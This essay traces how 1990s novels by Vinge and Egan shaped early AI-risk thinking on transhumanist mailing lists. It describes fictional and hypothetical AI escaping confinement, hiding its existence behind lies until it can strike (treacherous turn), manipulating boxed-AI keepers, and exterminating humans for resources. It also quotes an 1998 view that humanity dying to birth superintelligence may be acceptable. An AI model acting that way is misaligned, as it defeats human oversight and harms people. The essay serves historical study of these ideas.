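# Singularity and posthuman novels of the 1990s and their influence on thinking about AI risk

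## The singularity idea and the mailing lists that took it up

Four science-fiction novels written in the 1990s concern minds far more capable than any human's. In 1992 Vernor Vinge, an American novelist who also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, published *A Fire Upon the Deep*, about godlike machine intelligences. The Australian writer Greg Egan published *Permutation City* in 1994 and *Diaspora* in 1997; many characters in both are people running as software. The American writer Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002 or early 2003. Its central character is a computer that obeys the Three Laws, Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that a robot must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself, in that order of priority.

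Some of the first readers of these books were transhumanists, people who think that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits. In the late 1990s and just after, transhumanists on email lists developed an early theory of how to make a superintelligence (a mind enormously more capable than any human) safe. How much the novels contributed to that theory is hard to determine. A reader who writes that a book changed his plans is reporting its influence directly, while a recommendation shows only that he knew the book and liked it. Where a plot merely resembles a later theory, both may come from older ideas, and many such ideas existed in this case.

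### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge put the central idea into an essay as well as into fiction. In *Technological Singularity*, first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought people's existing models of the world would stop working at that point, leaving them unable to predict what came next.

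He saw four routes to it. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become linked to computers so closely that they count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend on computer hardware, and he based his forecast on its steady improvement up to then. He grouped networks and interfaces together as intelligence amplification, and thought they would probably reach superhuman intelligence more easily than a machine built from scratch. He had also hoped they would be safer, but admitted that he could not show it, because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition and a machine without that history might turn out more benign.

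The argument for a sudden break is about speed. Animals adapt through natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap, and they could also work on designing more intelligent machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, and wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

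The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge disagreed. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of thinking. He considered this the milder case and called it "weak superhumanity", meaning a humanlike mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be qualitatively better. To convey the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

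The other safeguard he considered was to build rules into the machine's mind. (His list of further sources includes "Runaround", the 1942 story in which Asimov set out the Three Laws.) He objected that rules strict enough to work would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition among makers would favour the more dangerous model. Similarly, he argued that any government that forbade such research would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

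Each of these arguments takes only a paragraph or so, and the one about the locked house is incomplete. A person locked in a house wants to get out, but a machine's goals depend on how it is built, and Vinge gave no reason why they must include escape. He did write that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions, but added that, as with starting an avalanche, the right nudge might not be obvious. He said little about what a superhuman machine's goals would be or where they would come from, which is the question that the later theory of safe AI took up.

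Vinge did not treat the Singularity as certain either. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If the minority was right, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, and the Singularity might never come. If it did come, Vinge thought humans might go extinct, and that extinction was perhaps not the most frightening outcome. Superhuman minds might instead keep human-level ones as components, the way engineers put small processors into appliances.

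Vinge thought in the essay that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had felt the first concrete effects of the idea. More and more of them sensed "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future, and soon. Vinge got around this problem in *A Fire Upon the Deep* by dividing the galaxy into zones that allow different levels of thought. Max More (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, called the device clever and the novel masterful. More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, read the book in February 1993, a month before Vinge presented the essay. Because the two works came out close together and grew out of the same difficulty, a reader in the mid-1990s could have picked up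 the idea from either.

### September 1998 on the Extropians list

The Extropy Institute ran the main transhumanist email list of the decade, known as the Extropians list. Its members included Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the programmer Hal Finney, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent notice of a searchable archive. The surviving record has a large gap at the start. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught AI theorist, supposed that the list dated from 1996, and another member, Harvey Newstrom, corrected him. *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) quotes Newstrom's explanation that the list had once been for paying members only, that they could not copy its messages to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of a library. If members argued over *A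 Fire Upon the Deep* or *Permutation City* when the books were new, most of what they wrote is gone, so a lack of surviving messages is little evidence that they didn't discuss them.

An unusually direct account by Yudkowsky survives from 7 September 1998, when he was eighteen. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he had grown up wanting to upload his mind (run it as software), explore the galaxy and build his own planet. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*, a 1987 story collection, from a library. On page 47 he read a sentence about human history reaching "a kind of singularity", after which the world would pass beyond human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew what he would do with "the rest of my life". Within months he had published his own essay, "Staring into the Singularity", whose first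 version dates from November 1996.

This is very strong evidence that a book redirected a life, but the book was not Vinge's 1992 novel. The sentence comes from his commentary on his own early fiction and briefly makes the argument he expanded in the 1993 essay. The novel did influence the message's vocabulary, since Yudkowsky used its term for godlike superintelligences, "Powers", without explaining it.

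By his own account, he came away from the reading sure that "the Powers will be ethical", which he took to mean that he would survive and that they would upgrade him into a Power. By September 1998 he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that ethics would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He had earlier assumed that they would erase humanity only if it threatened them, but now he accepted that efficiency might require it. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity barely changed as the probabilities of the darker outcomes varied between 0% and 90%, and he asked whether it was so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater.

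During the same weeks, the list was arguing over whether anyone could know such things about Powers. Hanson had collected comments on Vinge's Singularity from novelists, philosophers and scientists, and the discussion ran from 6 to 19 September. Much of it was about Vinge's comparison with animals. More quotes a 1997 version in which Vinge imagined bringing Mark Twain forward in time. Twain would understand the modern world after a day or two of explanation, whereas a goldfish given the same lessons would remain "permanently clueless". People after the Singularity would be in the goldfish's position.

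Finney found that the analogy supported less than Vinge wanted. Insects understand nothing about human society, yet they deal with humans reasonably well. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal and a possible threat, which is often correct, and keeps away. Lice, ants and cockroaches thrive around humans. Each insect has a crude model of the world that is detailed enough for its needs. Humans might similarly draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans, the beings that would descend from humans or be made by them, while missing nearly everything about their inner lives.

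Hanson's objection went deeper. A goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot form abstract ideas at all, and humans can. They have general language and a growing science of minds, and so the step from human to posthuman need not repeat the step from fish to human. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, which kept capable people from thinking about the period after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to disown it. (He and More doubted the predicted speed as well. Better computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, Hanson pointed out, without accelerating progress in hardware, because the design problems had become harder too.)

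Bostrom noticed that the strong claim, that nothing about the world after the Singularity can be known, would leave people who hoped for a good outcome with no reason to steer towards one version of that world over another. He thought that people could predict a good deal, because a superintelligence would have whatever values its makers gave it, barring a serious mistake, and would reshape the world to fit them. He did not think that a sufficiently intelligent being would necessarily adopt a worthy purpose of its own. He found it plausible that one could have the sole aim of turning the matter of the universe into park benches, though it was hard to see why anybody would build it.

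That directly contradicted Yudkowsky's view. In his contribution to Hanson's collection, he trusted superintelligent beings to work out what is truly good, and declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He warned against giving an AI arbitrary goals such as "serve humans", because the words in the goal could come to mean something else inside the machine. He credited Egan and Asimov for this point, without naming a book. The acknowledgement is small, but it concerns an argument about machine goals, unlike the page in *True Names and Other Dangers*.

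Vinge answered the list on 16 September and narrowed his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He left open what the posthuman world would be like, and enjoyed speculating about it. Among the possibilities, he ranked a very abrupt transition first and no Singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Three days later he again defended the size of the break. He thought it would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and might be so large that the idea of one continuing "us" no longer applied.

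Hanson gave up in some exasperation, concluding that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow superhuman minds. That seems a bit harsh, since a difference in kind between minds is a real claim. Still, "less understandable" is much weaker than "unknowable". It is compatible with Finney's butterfly and with any project to make a superintelligence safe, which requires someone to predict at least what the superintelligence will try to do.

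### Shock Level 4 and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky was by then losing patience with general discussion. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) praised the Extropians at their best as "extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but also repeated the usual complaints that there was too little discussion of what to do now, too few people with the means to do it, and too many poor posts. In April 1999 he started a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Its charter did not include safety among the list's topics, and it ruled out philosophy, ethics, and the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle.

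"Future shock" had a scale of its own. Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by how strange they are, in five Shock Levels:

- Level 0 is the technology of everyday life.
- Level 1 is the visible frontier, such as virtual reality or living to a hundred.
- Level 2 includes medical immortality and travel between planets, and he placed the average science-fiction fan here.
- Level 3, the level of most transhumanists, includes human-equivalent AI and uploading.
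- Level 4 is the Singularity, with Powers and the end of life as people know it.

*Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the nanotechnology organisation Foresight Institute, defines a person's level as the highest one that he or she can face with "calm acceptance". People soon began to use the scale to measure what fascinated them. In October 2000, Yudkowsky reminded the Extropians in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them.

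The SL4 list was named after the top of the scale. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000, citing the list's own archive. That date is consistent with a reply that Greg A (2000) posted on 2 April, which already mentioned "Vinge-style" automation without saying who Vinge was. The list was for discussing the strangest possibilities without stopping to defend the basics. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list. More than twenty years later, one participant recalled in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that a main topic was whether advanced AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and eventually persuaded the participant. If this late recollection is right, his view had changed a great deal since his message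 of September 1998.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, which published his near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* on 15 June 2001. Friendly AI was his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however powerful it becomes. He was mainly concerned with seed AI, which is designed to understand and improve itself repeatedly. Yudkowsky (2001) therefore ruled out any safeguard that relies on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain such a machine by force, which agrees with Vinge's view of confinement. He proposed designing the machine's goals so that it would want to be friendly and would correct its makers' mistakes about what friendliness is.

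Some SL4 members thought this was confinement under another name. In *Re: Sysop yet again*, Jeff Bone (2001) wrote that the fundamental failure of Friendliness was its attempt to constrain a Power, and that "safe" is a subjective judgement that may be dangerous to ask a Power to make. Brian Atkins, speaking for the institute, had already answered that nobody was giving a Power orders: "Powers decide for themselves what they want to do". Bone agreed entirely, but took this as support for his own side. He still called the institute's plan the best available.

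## A Fire Upon the Deep and the Blight

The word "Power" that Bone and Atkins argued over comes from *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The novel shared the 1993 Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes, with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*. Its villain is a Power called the Blight, which a group of fairly careful people accidentally bring to life in the first few pages.

### The Zones of Thought

If nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will do, a novelist cannot write the characters that an honest story about the far future needs. Vinge avoids this problem by making intelligence depend on location. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor* describes four concentric zones. No intelligence can exist in the Unthinking Depths, at the galaxy's core. The next zone is the Slow Zone, which includes Earth. Nothing there travels faster than light, and AI stays limited. Farther out, in the Beyond,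 ships travel faster than light, machines can be superhuman, and innumerable civilisations use a galactic network to trade and quarrel. The Powers live in the outermost zone, the Transcend, where minds can become godlike.

The critic John Clute (2020), introducing a new edition, traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system leaves a region of space that had been hampering every brain on Earth. Vinge turned that single event into a geography, which gave him a large middle region where people of roughly human ability could have adventures and explained why no superintelligence had already taken the whole galaxy. One of his characters compares the lower zones to the deep sea, where the superior beings at the surface cannot effectively reach, although they fish and sometimes poison the upper levels.

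Vinge still needed a way to show the Powers. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, written in 1993, he recalls a first draft in which Ravna, the main human character, was a secret agent. Her enemy was Straumli Realm, in that draft a warlike empire that had released the Blight as a last resort when facing defeat. He abandoned this version as "unacceptably weak". In the new version, Ravna travels with Pham Nuwen, a man whom a Power has rebuilt from old remains and partly inhabits. Pham gave Vinge "a direct witness" to the nature of the Powers. The prologue has no such witness. Vinge left himself a note beside a passage told from the Blight's point of view: "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!"

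### How the Straumers wake the Blight

That note survives in an annotated text of the novel. Vinge (1992) begins with an expedition from Straumli Realm, whose "archaeologist programmers" settle with their families above an archive just past the outer edge of the Beyond. The archive has been off every network for perhaps five billion years. The programmers joke about a mummy's curse and mean to be careful. They plan to use their own software, work by hand, skim the top of the archive, and learn a secret or two that will make the Realm rich. They are wary of a network link because an existing Power might seize the find.

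Later writers on AI risk call this "boxing", which means keeping a possibly dangerous system cut off and taking only information out of it. The only documented link from the novel is to Vinge's own essay of the following year. Yudkowsky did not appeal to the novel when he rejected confinement in 2001.

Vinge's notes record that he did not want to disparage "wealth seeking", and that in June 1991 he toned down the passage about the profit motive in a way he found mildly repugnant. Readers who see the prologue as a parable about reckless companies are finding more of that message than he wanted to include.

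Next, the humans follow the archive's "recipes," which specify data structures for their software to make and then machines. They assemble a network faster than anything at home, add nodes, and modify the nodes according to further recipes. The archive seems friendly, with many translation keys to guide them. Before long the computers they brought are only front ends to devices they do not understand. The humans have built all of this themselves, without anyone breaking in from outside. Ravna later explains that "documentation that claimed miracles" tricked them.

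The closest later idea is that a confined AI may get people to act for it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this in role-played conversations, playing a boxed AI that tried to persuade another person, using only text, to release it. There is no documented link between those conversations and the novel, and they differ in that the Straumers' archive supplies working instructions instead of pleading with anyone.

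One of the expedition's precautions was part of the trap. Early on, the archive had suggested that the settlement limit its traffic with the outside as a safety measure. As a result, no supply ship has visited for six months, and only an armed frigate and an empty container vessel are on the landing field. People who study AI oversight now worry about relying on an untrusted system to help design its own safeguards. That worry follows from ordinary prudence about any untrusted adviser and has no documented link to Vinge's sentence.

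The network then passes the human level "almost without the humans realizing". Two programs inside it notice, both created a few weeks earlier as copies of staff members Sjana and Arne Olsndot. One remarks that until the new mind is ready, it will feed the humans lies on every camera and in every message from home. The new mind, which is three days old, knows about the humans' secret plan to escape but lets them keep packing because they are still of some use.

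The Blight's concealment is the closest match between the prologue and the later theory. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour serves its aims, and strikes once nobody can stop it. The two cases differ slightly, since Bostrom's AI hides its intentions and the Blight hides its existence. There is no documented borrowing, and stories about prisoners who bide their time are far older than either book.

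The newborn then speeds up, so that each hour is longer for it than all the time before, then each minute, then each second. Searching the humans' databases, it finds that they loaded a quantum data container onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. It abandons its orderly schedule, and within ten seconds more has changed than in ten thousand years of a human civilisation. In his 2001 theory, Yudkowsky calls such a jump a "hard takeoff", a rise to superintelligence too fast for people to respond. Vinge and Yudkowsky could both have got the idea from Good's intelligence explosion of 1965, so the likeness is weak evidence that either had read the other.

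The frigate's crew have shut off most of its sensors and do not answer signals. The Blight's only weapon is a communications laser, too weak to melt steel at that distance. It plays the beam over the hull until it reaches a failure sensor on the faster-than-light drive. The ship has to respond to that sensor's warnings in order to jump. Through the sensor, and a backdoor it planted earlier through equipment on the ground, the Blight gets into the ship's systems with milliseconds to spare. It shuts down the controls, but too late to stop the drive, and the frigate explodes. A security engineer would call this a side channel, a way into a system through a part that its owners never thought of as an entrance. Vinge taught computer science and could have thought of this attack without a theory of AI.

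Meanwhile the slower container ship has escaped, and the newborn scarcely cares. In the first chapter (Tor's 2011 reissue), the ship carries the Olsndot family and more than three hundred children in cold sleep. A patch of what looks like grey fungus is growing out of the hull. "We made a monster, and ran," Arne Olsndot says. His wife thinks the fungus may be the answer to that monster.

### What the Blight does and what stops it

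From then on the Blight spreads largely by message. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a long close reading by an admirer with many complaints, quotes a warning posted on the galactic network. According to the warning, the Blight has captured a communications provider by sending it intelligent data packets. Anyone who has received such packets should discard them. Anyone who has processed them should be destroyed, along with every site on the same local network, even if that means destroying whole solar systems. Survivors should accept only messages that have passed through simple trade languages, presumably because translation would destroy any mind in the message.

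The Blight turns the peoples it conquers into equipment. One contributor to the network wonders whether any self-aware minds are left in the Blight's territory, or "only billions of teleoperated devices". Clute describes whole populations "husked into obscene puppets".

Other civilisations misjudge the Blight because they mistake it for a familiar threat. The network records a "Class Two perversion", a Power that preys on lesser minds, about once a century, and such Powers last about ten years. So the neighbours expect a decade of harm and some ruined worlds. Old One, the Power that rebuilt Pham, discovers only while the Blight is killing it that the Blight is instead "something very old, very big". *An Expert Review* describes the characters' fundamental error as predicting an unknown mind from the habits of known ones, which gave it time to build up its forces.

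The grey fungus turns out to be Countermeasure, a mindless device that beings above the Powers may have designed. Pham joins himself to it and directs it. It draws energy from the local sun, which goes dark for a while, and first pulls the conditions of the upper zones down to where he is. The boundary then rebounds, and the Slow Zone surges outward for thousands of light years, perhaps into the Transcend itself, leaving the Blight unable to think. Its fleet had been minutes away, but it is thirty light years off and can no longer travel faster than light, so it will need about a thousand years to arrive.

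Everyone else in that part of the galaxy suffers the same change. Ravna realises that Countermeasure is going to kill a million civilisations. Pham dies, and so do worlds that depended on advanced automation, which now fails. The other worlds lose their trade and contact for an age.

The remaining civilisations in the book survive because the physical conditions that superintelligence needs are removed, not because anyone reforms the Blight or outwits it for long. The nearest real policy would be a worldwide halt to the growth of computing power, which Yudkowsky dismissed in 2001. He wrote that before anyone claimed they could arrange such a halt, he would like to see them get every country to give up nuclear weapons as a test case. He planned instead to build a superintelligence with the right goals before somebody else built one with the wrong goals.

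### The novel in Yudkowsky's writing

Yudkowsky recommended *A Fire Upon the Deep* in the appendix to *Creating Friendly AI*, where it comes first in a short list of fiction with plot elements relevant to the subject, ahead of Egan's *Diaspora*. He calls it "especially noteworthy for the first seven pages", which must mean the prologue, and the rest "slower-paced, but still important". He does not say why those pages are noteworthy. The entry shows that he thought the prologue would help people who wanted to understand Friendly AI, but not that it helped him devise the idea.

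Others on the lists also valued the novel for its ideas. In *Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky* (1999), an Extropian who signed as Hal, presumably Finney, wrote that Vinge's new prequel had fewer topics of Extropian interest and lacked the earlier book's "grand-scale ideas". He found the human-scale cruelty of the prequel's villains more upsetting than the Blight's threat to the galaxy. The villains gave him a sick feeling, whereas readers had seen the Blight "only at a distance".

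The word "Power" changed its meaning when it passed from the novel into AI theory. In the novel a Power is a being of the Transcend, beyond human understanding, and characters recognise one by where it lives and what it does. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* repeats a suggestion from the mailing lists, whose author Yudkowsky could no longer recall, for grading minds by computing capacity. A "transhuman" would have three or four times the capacity of a human, a "superintelligence" a hundred or a thousand times, and a "Power" in Vinge's sense billions or trillions of times that of Earth's entire population. Yudkowsky estimated elsewhere in the glossary that a brain performs about 10^17 operations a second. At that rate six billion brains would perform about 6 × 10^26, so a Power would start near 10^36.

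The other borrowed word is "godshatter". When Old One dies, it forces part of itself into Pham's brain, which is much too small to hold a Power. The godshatter is the fragments of knowledge and purpose that remain there, which push his own thoughts aside and drive him to act for reasons he cannot fully explain.

Yudkowsky used the word in the title of a November 2007 essay about evolution, *Thou Art Godshatter*. He explains that natural selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies that relatives carry. An engineer would have built animals that wanted exactly this. Evolution could not, because no early brain could grasp the concept or foresee that a child who eats fat now will live through the winter. It produced brains that found certain things rewarding, such as fat, sugar, sex and the discovery of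 important truths, because these had usually led to descendants. The single goal had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When humans became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards, and eventually invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

The word appears only in the essay's title and last lines, and he mentions neither Vinge nor the novel, although he discusses one by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. Still, the word is so unusual that it almost certainly comes from Vinge's novel. The argument comes from evolutionary biology, however, and it reverses Vinge's image. Old One's fragments still serve their maker and eventually finish its work, while the essay argues that evolution's fragments serve us instead. Writers on AI alignment have kept using the essay because it is also relevant to machines. If selection for one goal produced minds that want other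 things, training a machine towards one goal might do the same. People on the forum LessWrong were still linking to the essay in January 2026.

A commenter there once wondered whether Yudkowsky might have invented Friendly AI several years earlier if he had encountered the Singularity through *A Fire Upon the Deep* instead of *True Names*. The idea has some merit, because the novel has a superintelligence that ruins civilisations, while the sentence that converted him in *True Names and Other Dangers* describes only a horizon beyond which nobody can see.

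His message of September 1998 is evidence against this. He was already using the novel's word for such minds but was still sure that they would be ethical. He may have picked the word up from other members without reading the book, in which case the message is weaker evidence. Reading the book would not necessarily have cured his optimism, because its characters regard the Blight as an aberration among Powers. It might well have made him worry sooner, but it could not have given him the theory, since nobody in it asks how to build a mind with good goals.

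### Cruelty and indifference

The Blight is also of limited use as a model of AI risk because it is so unusual among Powers. Ravna reflects that Powers may be malevolent, playful or indifferent, but nearly all have "better uses for their time than exterminating cockroaches". One LessWrong reader argued that the Blight is worse than a threat of extinction, since it seems to value doing horrible things to people even when this makes it less efficient. He tentatively concluded that we should be thankful if the worst thing a superintelligence wants is our atoms.

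AI theorists later made their argument about exactly that milder case. In 2001, Yudkowsky illustrated it with an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The AI has no hostility toward people, but it exterminates them in the course of turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky recalled first hearing this version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and he compared one variant to James P. Hogan's 1979 novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. He did not name Vinge as a source for this idea, the one that matters most to the theory.

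The prologue fits this argument better than the Blight's reputation suggests. The newborn Blight finds the doomed humans amusing, but otherwise it thinks of them as an inconvenience and later as microbes. It keeps them while they are useful and kills them when its schedule changes. When some escape, it decides that "the universe was welcome to them". Vinge writes that a human might call its final mood triumph, but that "simple hunger might be more accurate". In a cut line preserved in his notes, he asked what emotion a fungus needs when it simply is and simply spreads. The Blight's malice comes mainly from the later chapters, where other characters classify it and describe its victims.

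Yudkowsky wanted his readers to stop imagining AIs as villains. *Creating Friendly AI* warns repeatedly against the "Evil Hollywood AI", a machine with a human's resentments and wish to dominate. He called *The Matrix* an excellent film whose AIs "are not cognitively realistic". He was less consistent about *Terminator*, counting its Skynet among the Hollywood villains in an early chapter but saying in the appendix that the films' enemy machines lack the personality to qualify. He gave no such warning about the Blight, although it gloats a little.

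By 2007 he was objecting to the use of any fiction as a starting point. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that more than half the time when he brings up advanced AI, people respond with *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Some people defend this by saying that a science-fiction author has already tried to picture the future, so there is no need to start over. But an author picks one course of events out of a great many because it makes a good story. The Straumers' disaster can show a reader that a certain kind of mistake is conceivable, but it is not evidence of how often people would make it or how a real machine would behave.

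Some people doubted that the new strictness was sincere. The blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) quotes Jim Fehlinger, a regular critic of the Singularity's enthusiasts, who called it "the latest gambit among some of the hard-core futurists". The suspicion is understandable, given how many of these futurists came to the subject through novels. The strictness also had a practical purpose. The commenter who speculated about *True Names* wanted a history of AI risk to describe Vinge as a professor of computer science, because people so often dismissed the subject as "straight out of science fiction".

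Critics have since made the same objection to Yudkowsky's own work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, uses parables where it should give evidence, and that one of its three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI named Sable. A story can make an argument easier to follow without supporting it, so the complaint is fair wherever the book offers nothing else.

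A reader who returned to Vinge's Zones of Thought novels in 2026 was struck by how much they resembled daily life with language models, mostly in the lower zones. In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a managed infection turns experts into obsessive "analytical engines" who do translation, programming and data analysis on demand, and who go wrong in ways the reader found familiar. In *The Children of the Sky* (2011), the young refugees from the High Lab grew up with machines that did much of their thinking. Stranded in the Slow Zone, they can hardly program, and they rebel largely because they want those machines back at any risk. Another reader objected that Vinge's AIs had seemed much more agentic than language models. The first replied that people now build agents out of language models, and that the resemblance was in any case in the Slow Zone. Vinge mostly avoids saying what the Powers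 are doing in the Transcend.

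## Permutation City and Diaspora: minds as software

Greg Egan mostly avoided the difficulty Vinge faced in portraying superhuman minds. Some of the software people in *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* live for thousands of years, but they are about as clever as humans. Egan was more interested in what such people could do to their own minds and to the minds they create.

### Copies and the price of running them

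*Permutation City* won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg*. The novel begins around the middle of the twenty-first century, when doctors can scan a living person and a computer can run the scan as a program. Egan calls this program a Copy, and later writers usually call it an upload. A Copy has a simulated brain in a simulated body, and its surroundings are only as detailed as they need to be. In the extract published with Egan's online synopsis, *Permutation City* (Egan, 2007), a Copy named Paul Durham looks around his room. The program computes much more detail at the centre of his gaze than at the edges, and when he turns his back on a Bosch poster, it reduces the poster to a single grey rectangle.

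All this takes so much computing that Copies run seventeen times slower than real time. A Copy doesn't feel the delay, but while he lives through one day, more than two weeks pass for his family. Farnell (2000) explains in *Attempting Immortality* that even the richest Copies run at this rate, and the poorer ones end up in "slow clubs" that run even slower. They all depend on other people's machines and on the price of computing. Egan's uploads are mostly the ones in danger, because they think more slowly than everyone around them, whereas Vinge's prisoner in the locked house was dangerous because he thought a million times faster than his masters.

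### Durham's experiment and the dust theory

The original Durham makes Copies of himself to experiment on. They keep shutting themselves down, so he prevents the latest one from doing so. This Copy counts aloud while Durham changes how the computer runs him.

Speed makes no difference to what the Copy experiences. If the machine stopped for a year between two of his brain states, he could not notice, because he would have no brain state in which to notice it. Durham then has the computer produce ten seconds of states in reverse, starting with the final one, which already includes memories of having counted. The Copy still experiences himself counting upwards. Finally, Durham shuffles the states and spreads the work over machines far apart, and again the Copy notices nothing.

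The Copy concludes that his states form one continuous life because of what they contain, since each includes a memory of the one before. When and where the machine runs makes no difference, so perhaps the machine itself is unnecessary. The universe is full of unconnected events, which he calls dust. Somewhere among them, scattered over space and time, there should be a set that encodes his next state, and another that encodes the state after that. A commenter in *getting over dust theory*, a LessWrong discussion, generalizes this, arguing that the bits that describe our universe also describe an enormous number of other universes.

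Durham acts on this idea by designing a cellular automaton that can grow without limit. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that each change by a fixed rule according to the state of their neighbours. Durham sells places in his automaton to rich Copies, runs it briefly and switches it off. He expects it to carry on in the dust, and in the novel it does.

A reader can reject the argument's assumption that consciousness is nothing more than a certain kind of computation. The experiment is also flawed. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers, Egan admits that nobody could compute the Copy's state ten seconds ahead without computing thousands of states in between. To get around this, he suggests that the computer could first work out those states in an obscure code and then rewrite them in the ordinary one. But if the obscure version is already conscious, the Copy has lived through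 the ten seconds in the normal order before any scrambling starts. Egan also agrees that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's starting state determines what he will report afterwards, so he would give the same report whether or not he had experienced anything during the scrambled run.

The step from scattered computers to dust is the easiest part of the argument to resist. In all of Durham's trials a program produces the states, but in the dust nothing produces them. One can therefore hold that a series of states makes up a mind only if each state helps to cause the next. Egan replies that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. Some philosophers since David Hume have held this view, but many others disagree, and the theory fails without it.

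Egan does not take the theory very seriously, for a different reason. If every arrangement of dust that contains an observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a world with uniform laws by billions to one. We live in an orderly world, which is strong evidence against the theory, though he knows of no purely logical refutation.

Other readers found faults in the plot. The statistician Cosma Shalizi needed about half a day to argue himself out of the theory, and was still not certain it was altogether wrong. In *Simulated Leibniz*, he noticed that if the dust contains every consistent world, it contains Durham's new universe whether or not Durham launches it. The mathematician Yair Glasner found a more technical problem. Durham starts his automaton in a state that no earlier state could have produced, so that its inhabitants can trace their history back to a definite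 beginning. But a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill shows that an automaton has such states only if some of its other states have more than one possible predecessor, so the inhabitants could not be sure of tracing their history correctly.

Egan also points out that the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote an essay with essentially identical ideas, so later writers who use these ideas may not have got them from the novel.

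### The Autoverse and Peer

Maria Deluca, an unemployed programmer, spends money she can't spare on the Autoverse, a cellular automaton with its own simple chemistry. Everything in the Autoverse follows from a few rules, whereas Copies are simulated using many shortcuts, with no underlying physics. Durham hires Maria to design the seed of a whole biosphere, which would be too large for all the world's computers together to run but can run in his new universe. There the seed eventually evolves into the Lambertians, insect-like beings who develop their own science. They find an explanation of their world that does not need creators, and it starts to override the laws of the Copies' universe.

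The Lambertians win at the end of *Permutation City* because of a metaphysical principle that Egan says he never managed to make precise. They don't outwit or want to harm anyone. So although the ending resembles a story about makers who lose control of what they made, readers can learn little from it about how a real machine might escape control.

Egan's greatest regret about *Permutation City* is that he treated the evolution of intelligent life in the Autoverse uncritically. He later decided that anyone who did this would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because getting from micro-organisms to intelligence this way would mean that billions of sentient creatures struggled, suffered and died. He thought that real researchers might soon try to breed AI like this, and that an AI with such an origin would have every right to despise them.

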